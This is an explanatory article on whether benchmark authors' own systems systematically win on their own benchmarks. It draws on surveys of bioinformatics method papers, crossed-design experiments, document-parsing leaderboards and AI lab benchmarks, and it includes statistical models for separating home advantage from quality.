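# Do benchmark authors' own systems systematically win on their own benchmarks?

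## What it means for a benchmark's author to win on it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems, ranking them by their scores on the same tasks. The tasks often represent some real use, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of benchmarks, defines a benchmark as test data plus performance metrics that a community of researchers has typically chosen as a shared framework for comparing models. That definition fits benchmarks already in wide use, but a much smaller group first chooses the tasks and metrics, and this group often has a system of its own.

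A score of 80 means little until a reader knows what other systems score. Authors therefore compare a new system with baselines, which are existing systems, sometimes very crude ones. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) gives the example of an event that occurs in 5% of cases. A program that always predicts "no event" is wrong only 5% of the time, so a new method has to be wrong less often than that to be useful.

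A state-of-the-art claim is the stronger claim that a system beats every earlier one on the benchmark. Its reliability depends on which rival systems were included in the comparison. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2018) advises anyone introducing a new method to include the current best performers, a simple baseline and any widely used methods. Such claims have commercial value, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

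When benchmark authors enter their own system, it often comes first. Much the same happens when researchers test a new method in a comparison they designed. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, found that the new method lost in none of 43 papers. Such a win may mean that the system is better, but it may also include a home advantage, the part of the result that the system's quality and the test's difficulty do not explain.

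### Three situations that look alike

The most direct measurements concern papers that introduce a new method and test it on a design the authors chose themselves. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) uses "design" to mean the data sets, the competing methods and the evaluation criteria. The authors choose all of these to make a case for their method, and they are under pressure to make one. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) states that a new method has to beat its competitors in at least some situations to justify its existence. A paper on a method that beats no competitor is also hard to publish. Other teams may never use the design again.

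An organisation that publishes a benchmark for everyone and then enters its own system is in a different position, because the test stays in use and rivals can answer with better entries. Its win also carries more weight, because readers treat a public benchmark as a measurement rather than an argument. Bioinformatics offers one fairly clean case. In 2018 Rappoport and Shamir published a comparison of methods for sorting cancer patients into subtypes, which they intended as neutral, and a year later they added their own new method, NEMO, to the existing results. Nießl and colleagues think it especially unlikely that Rappoport and Shamir tailored the design to NEMO, since the pair had settled the design before they entered the method.

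Some companies leave their own products out of their rankings. *IBIB* (2026) is a benchmark that ranks eleven business AI systems. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, but none of the eleven is an Iterate.ai product or contains a component of one. This removes any home advantage, though the company still has an interest in the outcome because its competitors sell several of the eleven.

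A test designed for one paper can also become a public benchmark. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) cites the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a data set that tests whether a program can tell praise from criticism. It first appeared in a paper about a new method.

A developer that reports its own system's score on somebody else's benchmark doesn't design the tasks, but it still chooses which version of the system to run, which prompts and how much computing to use, and which results to publish. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results of the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Any inflation came from the reporting, not from the makers of the benchmarks.

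*The Benchmark Trap* also discusses FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. It is a borderline case because OpenAI paid for the benchmark, but the research organisation Epoch AI built it. OpenAI then used its score on FrontierMath to advertise the o3 model at the end of 2024. The two organisations kept the partnership quiet until the release and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the benchmark.

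### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that authors win on their own benchmarks may mean different things. The weakest version is that authors' own systems often rank first. Counting wins settles this, provided the benchmarks are selected by a fixed rule and not from memory of striking cases. The count also has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If five equally good systems compete, the authors' system should win about one time in five. Even a rate far above that wouldn't show why the authors' systems win.

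A stronger claim is that systems rank higher on their authors' own benchmarks than on benchmarks made by others. Wins on the authors' own benchmarks can't establish this, however many there are, because it requires comparing the same system with the same rivals on both kinds of benchmark. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, using each pair of methods as its own control.

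To show that the difference is caused by the design or by tuning (adjusting a system's settings, prompts or training to raise its score), a researcher has to change one ingredient and keep the rest fixed. Nießl and colleagues came close to such an experiment. They took two pairs of methods, tested each method on the design used for the other method in its pair, and then swapped the designs' components one at a time. Three of the four methods did worse on the other method's design than on their own, and changing the data sets had the largest effect. As the researchers acknowledge, four methods are too few to generalise from, but the approach can identify a cause, which counting wins cannot.

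The strongest claim is that somebody intended the advantage, and scores alone cannot establish it. It requires evidence about people, such as an admission like LeCun's or a record of runs that a team made and then left out. *The Benchmark Trap* criticizes the industry severely but concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Nießl and colleagues think malice is usually not the explanation, since honest researchers face many ambiguous design choices and find good reasons for the ones that match their hopes.

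### Separating home advantage from quality

A simple model keeps the quantities apart:

score = system quality + test difficulty + h + noise

The home advantage, h, is measured in points and applies only to the test authors' own systems. Test difficulty shifts every system's score by the same amount, downwards if the test is hard. Noise is the chance variation in a particular run.

Suppose that the makers of system A and the makers of system B each publish a test, and that both systems take both tests.

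| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A's test | 80 | 70 |
| B's test | 72 | 78 |

Each system wins at home. Difficulty drops out of the gap between them on either test, because it affects both alike. Leaving noise aside, that gives two equations:

10 = (A's quality − B's quality) + h

−6 = (A's quality − B's quality) − h

Adding them shows that twice the difference in quality is 4 points, and subtracting them shows that twice h is 16 points. So h is 8 points, and A is better than B by only 2. As a check, taking 8 points off each home score leaves A at 72 and B at 70 on both tests.

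This answer assumes that the home advantage, h, is the same for both systems. Without that assumption, the four scores determine only the sum of the two home advantages, which is 16 points. If A gained 12 points at home and B gained 4, B would be the better system by 2 points. A third party's test would show which system is better, since neither would have a home advantage on it.

The calculation also assumes that a point on one test is worth a point on the other and that both tests used the same versions of the two systems. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 3 points, the estimates of h and of the difference in quality also have a standard error of 3 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. The model has no term for a system being better at some kinds of task than at others, so if a system happens to suit its authors' test, h includes that advantage.

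A reader cannot work out h from one benchmark alone. On A's test, the difference in quality and h add up to 10 points, so A's system could be 10 points better with no home advantage, or the two systems could be equally good with an h of 10. Testing more rivals on the same benchmark does not help, because A's score always includes both its quality and its home advantage.

A benchmark with items from several makers is a partial exception, since it amounts to several small tests. *SemVerBench* (2026) measures how well language models understand the rules by which software selects compatible versions of its components. It compared each model's accuracy on 60 items proposed by its own vendor's models with its accuracy on 120 items proposed by other vendors' models. No model did significantly better on the items from its own vendor's models. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, 10 points, which could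 still be chance (p ≈ 0.10). Gemini did significantly worse on items from its own vendor's models (70.0%) than on the rest (83.9%). By the formula, though, such a gap reflects both h and the difficulty of the items. If Gemini's items were hard for every model, Gemini could score low on them and still have a home advantage.

The pattern in the worked example, where every contestant wins on its own benchmark, does occur in practice. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three language models act as benchmark authors. Each model wrote passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, for which models have little training data, and then graded all three models' English translations. The table gives each translator's average rank over four languages; lower is better.

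| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the others' tests. For Claude that is 1.123 − 1.673, or −0.550, the largest of the three. Claude came last on both of the other tests and first on its own. Using ranks removes differences in difficulty between tests, but a model with an advantage on its own test also pushes the other models down the ranking there, so the figure measures bias relative to the other models, not against a true ranking.

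Statisticians already split benchmark scores in a similar way. NIST, the US standards institute, applied a family of statistical models to the results of 22 large language models on three benchmarks to estimate item difficulty and divide the variation in scores into components. Home advantage would be another term in such a statistical model.

### Innocent explanations

A team that understands a problem well enough to write a good test for it can probably also build a good system. If that is why its system wins, the win reflects the system's quality, and the system should do about as well on other people's tests. NEMO did perform well on the design used by a rival system's authors, though its results were slightly worse in some of the variations that Nießl and colleagues tried. Progress can also contribute to such wins, since new systems should beat older ones on average, and Buchka and colleagues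 found that they do in later neutral comparisons.

A team also builds its test around the problem it set out to solve. This gives its method a real advantage, but only on that problem, and the advantage shows up in h. NEMO can handle patients with missing measurements, and its authors tested it on both complete and incomplete data. It beat its rivals by more on the incomplete data. PINSPlus, the other method in that exchange, needs complete data, so its authors had no reason to test anything else, and neither team rigged its design. A hospital with gaps in its records has good reason to take NEMO's home result seriously, while one with complete records has less.

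Sometimes the score that a system's makers report is accurate and the score that outsiders measure is too low, because outsiders know the system less well and may choose poor settings for it. Nießl and colleagues could not rule out that their own inexperience caused part of the drop they measured.

Publication can also produce a surplus of wins that no single author is to blame for. Boulesteix and colleagues imagined ten teams with the same idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One sees an improvement by luck, and another adjusts the method until an improvement appears, so readers see only these two successes.

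### What makes a comparison neutral

The direct way to keep h out of a result is to leave the comparison to people who have no system in it. In their 2013 paper Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for a neutral comparison:

- The comparison itself is the main focus of the article, and the authors are not using it to introduce a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral.
- The authors choose the evaluation criteria, the methods and the data sets in a rational way.

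The condition about the authors is the most demanding. Boulesteix and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the authors should prefer none of the methods and, at least as a group, have about equal experience with each. Boulesteix and colleagues call the requirements very difficult to fulfil in practice. Someone who published one of the methods being compared six months ago is an obvious doubtful case. A specialist in one family of methods is a less obvious one, because they may use those methods more skilfully without wanting them to win.

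Weber and colleagues accept an alternative, in which the group running the benchmark involves each method's original authors, so that every system runs under the best conditions, and reports who declined. All the systems then benefit from expert handling, not just one. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) points out that neutral authors still have many choices to make about data and analysis, and different reasonable choices can produce different winners.

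A paper that introduces system C and compares it with A and B can still provide neutral evidence about A and B, because its authors usually have no stake in which of those two ranks higher. Boulesteix and colleagues considered collecting these secondary comparisons but advised caution, because authors focused on a new method probably give older methods less attention than they would get in a dedicated comparison, and may underestimate their performance.

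## How often authors' own systems come first

*The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the statistics blog Simply Statistics, describes a series of talks at a genome informatics meeting about programs that match short DNA fragments to their place in a genome. In every results table, the speaker's own program came first and a program called Bowtie came second. The blogger, who was sitting next to Bowtie's developer, thought each speaker had adjusted the comparison to suit their own program, and felt able to conclude only that Bowtie was the best. The speakers had no obvious reason to favour Bowtie over other competing programs, so its consistent second place is stronger evidence than their own first places. Even so, the results don't show that Bowtie was better than the speakers' programs, each of which may really have beaten it.

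Calculating a rate from stories like this requires deciding in advance which papers or benchmarks to include, what ties an author to a system, and what counts as a win. It also matters how often benchmark authors enter systems of their own. *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability* (2023) covers 62 benchmarks of software for analysing data on individual cells. In more than 60% of them, the authors had no part in any of the methods they tested. A count of wins by authors' own methods in that field would therefore describe fewer than 40% of the benchmarks.

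### Surveys of published papers

The blog post shares its title with *The self‐assessment trap*, a paper by an IBM team, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011). They surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods, focusing on computational systems biology, the study of living systems through computer models. The authors' own method tended to be the best "in an unreasonable majority of cases", and no paper presented its authors' method as good but not the best. Norel and colleagues partly blame journals, because referees and editors require authors to compare their own methods with others. Stolovitzky had an interest in an alternative because, as Simply Statistics points out, he helped to develop the DREAM challenges, in which organisers set the assessment and developers submit their methods to it.

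The number of wins in such a survey depends on how many metrics each paper uses. Norel and colleagues found that most papers reporting the best performance used only one or two metrics, and that when a paper used more than two, most methods failed to be best on all of them. Suppose that a new method is exactly as good as its four rivals and that a paper compares them on four unrelated metrics. The new method has a 20% chance of coming first on a given metric, a 59% chance of coming first on at least one (1 − 0.8⁴), and about a 1 in 600 chance of coming first on all four. Real metrics overlap, which brings these figures closer together, but a survey that accepts a first place on any metric will still find many more winners than one that requires first place on every metric.

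Boulesteix and colleagues used a clearer selection rule in their 2013 survey. They checked the titles of about 5,100 articles published in seven journals between 2010 and 2012 for work on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Of the 59 relevant articles they found, 55 compared at least two methods on real data. Forty-three of these introduced a new method, and the other 12 only compared existing ones.

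The absence of losses among the 43 doesn't amount to 43 first places. Boulesteix and colleagues sorted the papers' conclusions into three groups:

- The new method is more accurate than the others in general.
- It is about as accurate as the others but has some other advantage, such as speed, or does better in particular cases.
- It performs much like the others, and the authors point to no specific advantage.

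The groups were similar in size, with the first slightly ahead, so only a little over a third of the papers claimed an outright win. The researchers admit that the sorting was highly subjective, and they relied on each paper's conclusions without checking the figures behind them. Most of the 43 papers also presented several variants of the new method, which gave it several chances to do well.

By contrast, five of the 12 comparisons of existing methods reported no clear winner. But 12 is a small sample, and Boulesteix and colleagues ran no significance tests. They also chose a topic and journals they knew well, so the figures may not hold for other fields.

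Other biologists have the same impression of their literature. Peters, Brenner and colleagues (2018), in *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place*, write that essentially every paper introducing a method claims that it outperforms all the others, and that not all of these claims can be correct. They could all be correct if each method improved on everything before it, but steady progress would not make two existing methods swap ranks from one paper to the next.

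In *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning*, Livesey and Marsh (2022) reviewed the papers that introduced 25 programs for predicting whether a change in a gene is likely to cause disease. They ranked the programs within each paper by their reported scores. Where a paper contained several benchmarks, they preferred one whose data the programs had not trained on, which should if anything have made the new program less likely to win. The new program still came first in almost all the papers.

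Livesey and Marsh discuss two exceptions. Eigen did worse than the older PolyPhen-2 on missense variants, which swap one building block of a protein for another. It came first when its authors added nonsense variants, which cut the protein short. Envision came last in its authors' comparison of how well systems identify disease-causing missense variants. Livesey and Marsh think this is probably because its main purpose is to predict the results of laboratory experiments on mutated proteins.

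The clearest reversal involves a program called Fathmm, which came first when its authors tested ten programs, including MutPred. Two later comparisons by other groups ranked MutPred ahead of Fathmm. Both appeared in papers introducing other programs, SuSPect and DEOGEN2, so their authors had no obvious stake in how Fathmm and MutPred ranked. Both programs were in the first test, so progress can't explain the reversal. Fathmm may have suited the data in its own paper.

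DEOGEN, the predecessor of DEOGEN2, beat five other programs in the paper that introduced it, including SIFT, MutationAssessor and PolyPhen-2. On a separate blind test set in the DEOGEN2 paper, it did worse than those three.

### Document-reading leaderboards

Public leaderboards, unlike papers, stay open to new entries. The best count of how often benchmark makers and sponsors win on their own leaderboards covers software that turns scanned pages and other documents into usable text. Omer (2026), in *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*, collected thirteen leaderboards for such software and found ten with an entry from the benchmark's maker or sponsor. All ten entries were in the top three, and seven were first.

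| Benchmark | Maker or sponsor | Its entry | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParseBench | LlamaIndex | LlamaParse Agentic | 1 |
| Nanonets IDP Leaderboard | Nanonets | Nanonets OCR-3 | 1 |
| OpenDataLoader Bench | OpenDataLoader | opendataloader (hybrid) | 1 |
| Unstructured SCORE | Unstructured | Unstructured's own system | 1 |
| RealDocBench | Extend | Extend's own system | 1 |
| LongExtractionBench | Reducto (sponsor) | Reducto Deep Extract | 1 |
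| MORE | Tencent researchers | HunyuanOCR | 1 |
| OmniDocBench | OpenDataLab | MinerU2.5-Pro | 2 |
| olmOCR-Bench | Ai2 | olmOCR 2 | 3 |
| MDPBench | Developers of MonkeyOCRv2 | MonkeyOCRv2-B | 3 |

These rankings are Omer's own readings from 1 September 2026, and none of the ten has been confirmed. He published them on the website of Artifex, which sells document software and has its own engine, so the company gains if buyers distrust its competitors' leaderboards. Omer acknowledges the incentive, writing that if Artifex published such a benchmark, he would fully expect its engine to finish near the top.

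Some of Omer's choices also affect the total. He doesn't explain how he found the thirteen leaderboards. He counts a benchmark's sponsor as well as its maker, and he uses each benchmark's headline result, which on RealDocBench is the score for answering questions about documents. He recorded the standings on a single day rather than at each benchmark's launch, so a maker may have improved its entry many times after launch. Omer thinks teams do test successive releases against their own benchmarks.

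He also gives results on other benchmarks for two of the ten systems. HunyuanOCR came first on MORE with a score of 92.42, but 18th on OmniDocBench with 89.95. The fall of 17 places matters more than the drop in score, which means little on its own because the two benchmarks differ in difficulty. The team behind OmniDocBench also has a system in that ranking, MinerU2.5-Pro, but it can account for only one of those places. On MDPBench, HunyuanOCR scored 68.3.

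olmOCR 2 came third on its makers' benchmark with 82.4. On the table-extraction part of another benchmark, PDF Parse Bench, a version called olmOCR-2-7B came 21st of 22. That test covers only tables, so olmOCR may read tables badly and most other things well. Omer chose both examples to show how far results can diverge, and he reports no away results for the other eight systems.

### Benchmarks made by AI laboratories

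Large AI laboratories also test their own models on benchmarks they build, and those models don't always come first. Two examples date from late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model must answer all four variants correctly on each of four attempts, so it gets no credit for a family if any of the sixteen answers is wrong.

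*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first by this measure, with 92.4% of families. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, managed 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 managed 73.7%. Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Neon, came third behind two OpenAI models, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The same three models led when each answer was counted separately, but the gap between them almost vanished, with Astra at 97.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol at 97.3% and Neon at 96.8% (Faisal, 2026).

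The way Google's team selected questions may even have hurt its own models. According to Kelly and colleagues, each family began with a seed question, which qualified only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so a seed had more chances to qualify through a Google model's mistake than through an OpenAI model's. If newer models share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, this would lower Google's scores relative to OpenAI's, but nobody has measured whether it did.

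The other example is Amazon's internal benchmark, FMR-Bench. Amazon (2026) used it to present Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download. The benchmark has three tests based on work from across Amazon's businesses, and the company published results for Ergo and twelve other models.

The table below includes only tests from laboratories that make models and have published scores on the tests for both their own models and their rivals'. Both releases date from between 24 November and 1 December 2026.

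| Test | Maker | First place at launch | Maker's best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam (complete families) | Google | GPT-6.2 Astra, 92.4% | Gemini 4 Neon, 3rd of 18 |
| FMR-Bench, AI SWE | Amazon | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3 | Ergo, 65.4, 4th of 13 |
| FMR-Bench, Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6 | Ergo, 20.5, 4th of 13 |
| FMR-Bench, Code Quality | Amazon | Claude Fable 5.2, 51.6 | Ergo, 32.1, 4th of 13 |

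Two makers are far too few to estimate how often authors' own systems come first, and the three Amazon rows are really one case. These results do rule out the claim that authors' own systems always win on their own benchmarks.

Whether Ergo lost on Amazon's own tests depends on which models it is compared with. Amazon's announcement emphasises Ergo's rank among models with downloadable weights, and in that group of eight it came first on all three internal tests. It beat its closest rival there, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on only one of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon also reported. If Ergo's four wins over Kimi had fallen at random among the twelve tests, they would have included all three of Amazon's only about 2% of the time. However, three tests by the same maker are likely to favour the same systems, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

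Amazon, however, believes its internal tasks are the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform for customers, because it kept the data behind them out of training. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, so under Amazon's explanation, Kimi's scores on those may be too high, rather than Ergo's scores on the internal tasks. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

### What chance would produce

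If each of the ten document-reading leaderboards had 20 entrants ranked in random order, each affiliated system would have a 3 in 20 chance of finishing in the top three. On average, the ten affiliated systems would take 1.5 top-three places, including 0.5 first places. The chance that all ten would finish in the top three is 0.15¹⁰, or about 6 in a billion.

This shows that the order wasn't random, but that was already expected. A leaderboard may rank old or free tools beside the latest commercial products, and an organisation that can afford to build a benchmark can probably afford to build a strong system. A fairer comparison assumes that the affiliated system is one of a few equally good systems that are better than all the others.

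| Assumption about each affiliated system | Expected top-three places | Expected first places | Chance of seven or more firsts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 equal entrants | 1.5 | 0.5 | about 1 in 12 million |
| One of five equal leaders | 6 | 2 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| One of three equal leaders | 10 | 3.3 | about 1 in 50 |
| Omer's count | 10 | 7 | |

If every affiliated system is one of the three best in its field, ten top-three places are expected, and the most striking figure in Omer's tally is not evidence of anything. Seven first places are still more than expected if the three leading systems in each field are equally good. But that equality is a guess, and if the makers had the best system in most of these fields, seven first places would be unremarkable too.

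Makers can also enter more than one system. Google had at least four of the 18 models on Humanity's First Exam. If the models were ranked at random, a company with four entries would have a 22% chance of coming first and a 55% chance of at least one place in the top three. A company with one entry would have only a 17% chance of a top-three place. Neon's third place is therefore close to what Google could expect by chance.

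### Losses that stay unpublished

These counts cover only published results. Omer suspects that organisations quietly drop benchmarks on which their own product loses. He gives no examples, and they would be hard to find, but a small calculation shows how strong the effect could be.

Let p be the share of all benchmarks, published or not, on which the maker's own system comes first. Let r be the rate at which makers publish their losses, relative to the rate at which they publish their wins. Then

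share of wins among published benchmarks = p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

Suppose 100 organisations each build a benchmark and test their own system against four equally good rivals. With no home advantage, p is 0.2 and 20 of them win. If all 20 winners publish but only one loser in ten does, readers see 20 wins and 8 losses, a home-win rate of 71%, which is close to Omer's seven in ten. If half the losers published instead, the rate would be 33%.

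Selective publication would have to be much stronger to explain the journal survey. Boulesteix and colleagues write that most researchers, themselves included, probably have more disappointing ideas than ideas that work. Suppose half of all new methods are worse than existing ones. Losing methods would then have to be published only about one-sixtieth as often as the others to give an even chance of 43 papers in a row without a loss. Journals may be that selective, but researchers can also keep adjusting a method until it no longer loses, and a survey of finished papers can't show how often they do.

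The filter probably varies with the purpose of the benchmark. A company that builds a test to sell its product has little reason to publish the results if the product loses. By contrast, the main finding of Kelly and colleagues, that all 18 models were less reliable than their ordinary scores suggest, doesn't depend on a Google model coming first.

Boulesteix and colleagues suggest reporting failed methods in large comparison studies, where a negative result doesn't need its own paper. They think publishing every failure wouldn't be a sensible solution, because there would be too many and most would interest nobody.

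## How the same systems do on other people's tests

A win by a test's own author is easier to judge once somebody else has compared the same systems. Buchka and colleagues collected such repeat comparisons for software that cleans data from the 450K chip. The chip measures methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at about 450,000 places in the genome, and its raw readings need cleaning before anyone can analyse them. Dozens of cleaning methods exist, and many appear both in a paper by their own authors and in later comparisons by other people.

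### One pair of methods, compared twice

The study follows each pair of methods through three steps:

1. Method A already exists. The authors of a newer method, B, compare it with A in the paper that introduces B, and they want B to do well.
2. Other researchers later compare A and B again. Some of them are introducing a third method, C, and include A and B as baselines. Others are running a benchmark study with no method of their own.
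3. Buchka and colleagues record which of the two ranked higher each time, and count how often B won in its authors' paper and how often it won later.

If B is really better than A, it should tend to win on both occasions.

The team found 27 relevant papers. In the main analysis they treated each paper's overall ranking as one result, which gave 19 usable pairs. In a second analysis they counted each test within a paper separately, which gave 28 pairs. A tie counted as half a win.

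| What counts as one comparison | Newer method's wins in the paper introducing it | Newer method's wins in later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A whole paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| A sub-study | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

The home rate is lower for sub-studies because a method can lose several individual tests and still win in the paper overall. Authors report some of these losses.

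The later neutral comparisons are a better baseline for the 94.7% than 50%, the rate for two equally good methods. If a field is making progress, the newer method should win more than half the time on a fair test, and the neutral comparisons already include that progress. Measured this way, about 14 points of the newer methods' lead over 50% are progress, and about 30 are excess over the neutral comparisons. For sub-studies, the figures are 11 and 22.

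The excess is a home advantage measured as a win rate. It measures how often the winner changes, but not by how much, so a narrow lead that becomes a narrow deficit counts as much as a large drop. It also includes luck. Suppose every new method has a 64% chance of beating its older rival on a fair test, and journals publish only the papers in which it does. The home rate would then be 100% and the later rate 64%, even if nobody had tailored a test or neglected a rival.

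Buchka and colleagues present their study as an illustration, and they did not search the literature systematically or judge the papers' quality. Many comparisons share a paper or a method, so they could not calculate confidence intervals. With only 19 home comparisons, one different verdict would move the home rate by 5 points. Later papers may also have used newer versions of a method or combined it with different cleaning steps. Most of these problems add noise without favouring either side. The lack of blinding is more worrying, because the person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a method, expected those papers to be optimistic, and sometimes had to interpret unclear graphs. All the evidence comes from software for one chip, so the gap may be a different size in other fields.

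### Two teams' tests, swapped

Unlike the win rates, the crossed experiment by Nießl and colleagues shows some of what goes wrong when a method is run on a test other than its authors' own.

The researchers looked for papers that introduced a method and had public code that reproduced the published results. Most papers did not meet this requirement, so the researchers stopped after finding two for each of two tasks. They first reran each method on its own authors' design and confirmed that it did well there. They chose the settings for the other paper's design before seeing any results, so that they could not favour one method.

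The first pair is PINSPlus and NEMO, the two cancer-subtyping methods, which both use three kinds of molecular data. Useful subtypes are groups of patients that differ in a medically important way, such as survival time.

| | Design by PINSPlus's authors | Design by NEMO's authors |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets used | 34 | 10 |
| Rival methods | 3 | 7, plus 2 that Nießl and colleagues could not run |
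| What counts as success | Groups differ in survival | Groups differ in survival or in up to six clinical variables, such as tumour progression |

PINSPlus clearly won on its own authors' benchmark. It found groups with significantly different survival in 25 of the 34 data sets, and its result was stronger than any rival's in 21 of those. On the benchmark by NEMO's authors, which compared eight methods, PINSPlus was among the three worst by number of data sets with a significant survival difference, sixth by average strength of the survival differences, and fourth by average number of clinical variables that differed between groups.

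NEMO did much better. It found significant survival differences in 16 of the 34 data sets that PINSPlus's authors chose. PINSPlus found them in 25, but NEMO still beat the three rivals those authors had chosen.

To find out why PINSPlus fell, Nießl and colleagues ran all eight combinations of the two teams' data, competing methods and scoring. On survival, PINSPlus came first in every combination that used its own authors' data and ranked near the bottom with the other team's data. NEMO's authors had calculated statistical significance more strictly, but this did not change PINSPlus's rank.

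It is surprising that the data mattered so much, because both teams took it from the same public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. All ten cancers in the smaller collection are also in the larger one. In the version its authors prepared, PINSPlus found significant survival differences for nine of those ten. Nießl and colleagues conclude that much of the drop came from how the two teams prepared the data.

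The two papers prepared the data very differently. The NEMO paper kept only the 5,000 most variable methylation measurements for each cancer, while the PINSPlus paper kept more than 20,000, and for some cancers more than 360,000. For one type of lung cancer, one team had 110 patients and the other had 341. The teams also treated missing values differently and had probably downloaded different versions of some files. Neither approach is obviously wrong, and the published code doesn't show whether the PINSPlus team tried other preparations first. A hospital that wants to use PINSPlus would need to know which version of the prepared data its own data resembles.

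NEMO ranked first or second on every measure in six of the eight combinations. It did considerably worse on two measures only when the data came from PINSPlus's authors and the competing methods and scoring came from NEMO's authors. NEMO's authors had settled their design beforehand but could still have shaped the method around it. NEMO's results elsewhere give little sign that they did.

### A second pair, on simulated data

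SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. Each method's authors tested it mainly on simulated data, where the right answer is known. Both teams scored methods by AUC, where 1 means perfectly separating these genes from the rest and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because they used the same measure, their tests could differ only in the data and the competing methods.

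SFMEB ranked first in 13 of its authors' 15 simulated settings. In the 24 settings designed by MBCdeg's authors, it scored below every rival in 17 and clearly above them all in five. Its score stayed near 0.65 in all 24, so its rank changed mostly because its rivals' scores did. That score was below 0.72, its lowest median in its own authors' settings.

In its authors' own simulations, MBCdeg did well when no more than 45% of the genes differed between the groups. When 55% or more did, it sometimes failed badly, and its authors discussed these failures at length. In the other team's simulations, it came last in 10 of 15 settings and second in four. It failed badly in four of the 15 settings, and at least 60% of the genes differed in all four. Part of its poor performance in the other team's simulations therefore reflects a weakness that its authors had already reported.

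The choice of simulated data again mattered much more than the choice of rival methods, although the two teams' rivals overlapped. Nießl and colleagues also found a mistake in the scoring code used by SFMEB's authors. It affected only the rivals, sometimes turning a low AUC into a high one. Correcting it made SFMEB's win on its authors' own test clearer.

Requiring working public code may have selected for unusually careful teams, so methods that nobody can rerun might lose even more on other people's tests.

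### Fourteen ways to predict genetic risk

A much larger set of comparisons covers polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a person's disease risk or another trait. Sebastian, Yu and Jin (2026), in *A literature-derived benchmarking database for single-ancestry polygenic risk score construction methods*, collected results for 14 methods from 26 papers. They left out simulations, which they think tend to favour the method a paper proposes.

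The researchers split each experiment into pairs of methods, counted the more accurate method in each pair as the winner, and combined the wins using a ranking algorithm. The algorithm works like a random walk that tends to move towards methods with better records, and the methods where the walk spends the most time rank highest. It can rank two methods that nobody has compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other methods connects them.

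One ranking uses 929 comparisons from papers that introduced methods, and another uses 6,431 comparisons from papers that applied or benchmarked existing ones. The table shows 11 of the 14 methods.

| Method | Rank in papers introducing methods | Rank in application and benchmarking papers |
|---|---|---|
| LDpred2 | 1 | 1 |
| AnnoPred | 2 | 2 |
| DBSLMM | 5 | 11 |
| SBayesR | 6 | 8 |
| lassosum | 7 | 5 |
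| lassosum2 | 8 | 4 |
| PRS-CS | 9 | 10 |
| SCT | 10 | 3 |
| PRS-CS-auto | 12 | 9 |
| LDpred2-inf | 13 | 13 |
| C+T | 14 | 14 |

The two best and two worst methods kept their places, so papers by methods' authors would have been enough to identify them. The changes among the other methods are harder to interpret. DBSLMM fell six places, which looks like the loss of a home advantage, but SCT rose seven.

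A paper that introduces a method also tests older methods developed by other people, so these two rankings don't strictly separate authors' tests of their own methods from tests by others. SCT may have ranked low in the papers introducing methods because it was often included as a rival that somebody else wanted to beat. If authors generally favour their own new methods, newer methods will rank higher than they should and older ones lower. Sebastian and colleagues did find that newer methods tended to rank higher in the papers introducing methods, while publication date mattered less in the other ranking. But lassosum2, the newest of the 14 methods, did better in other people's papers, so the pattern isn't uniform.

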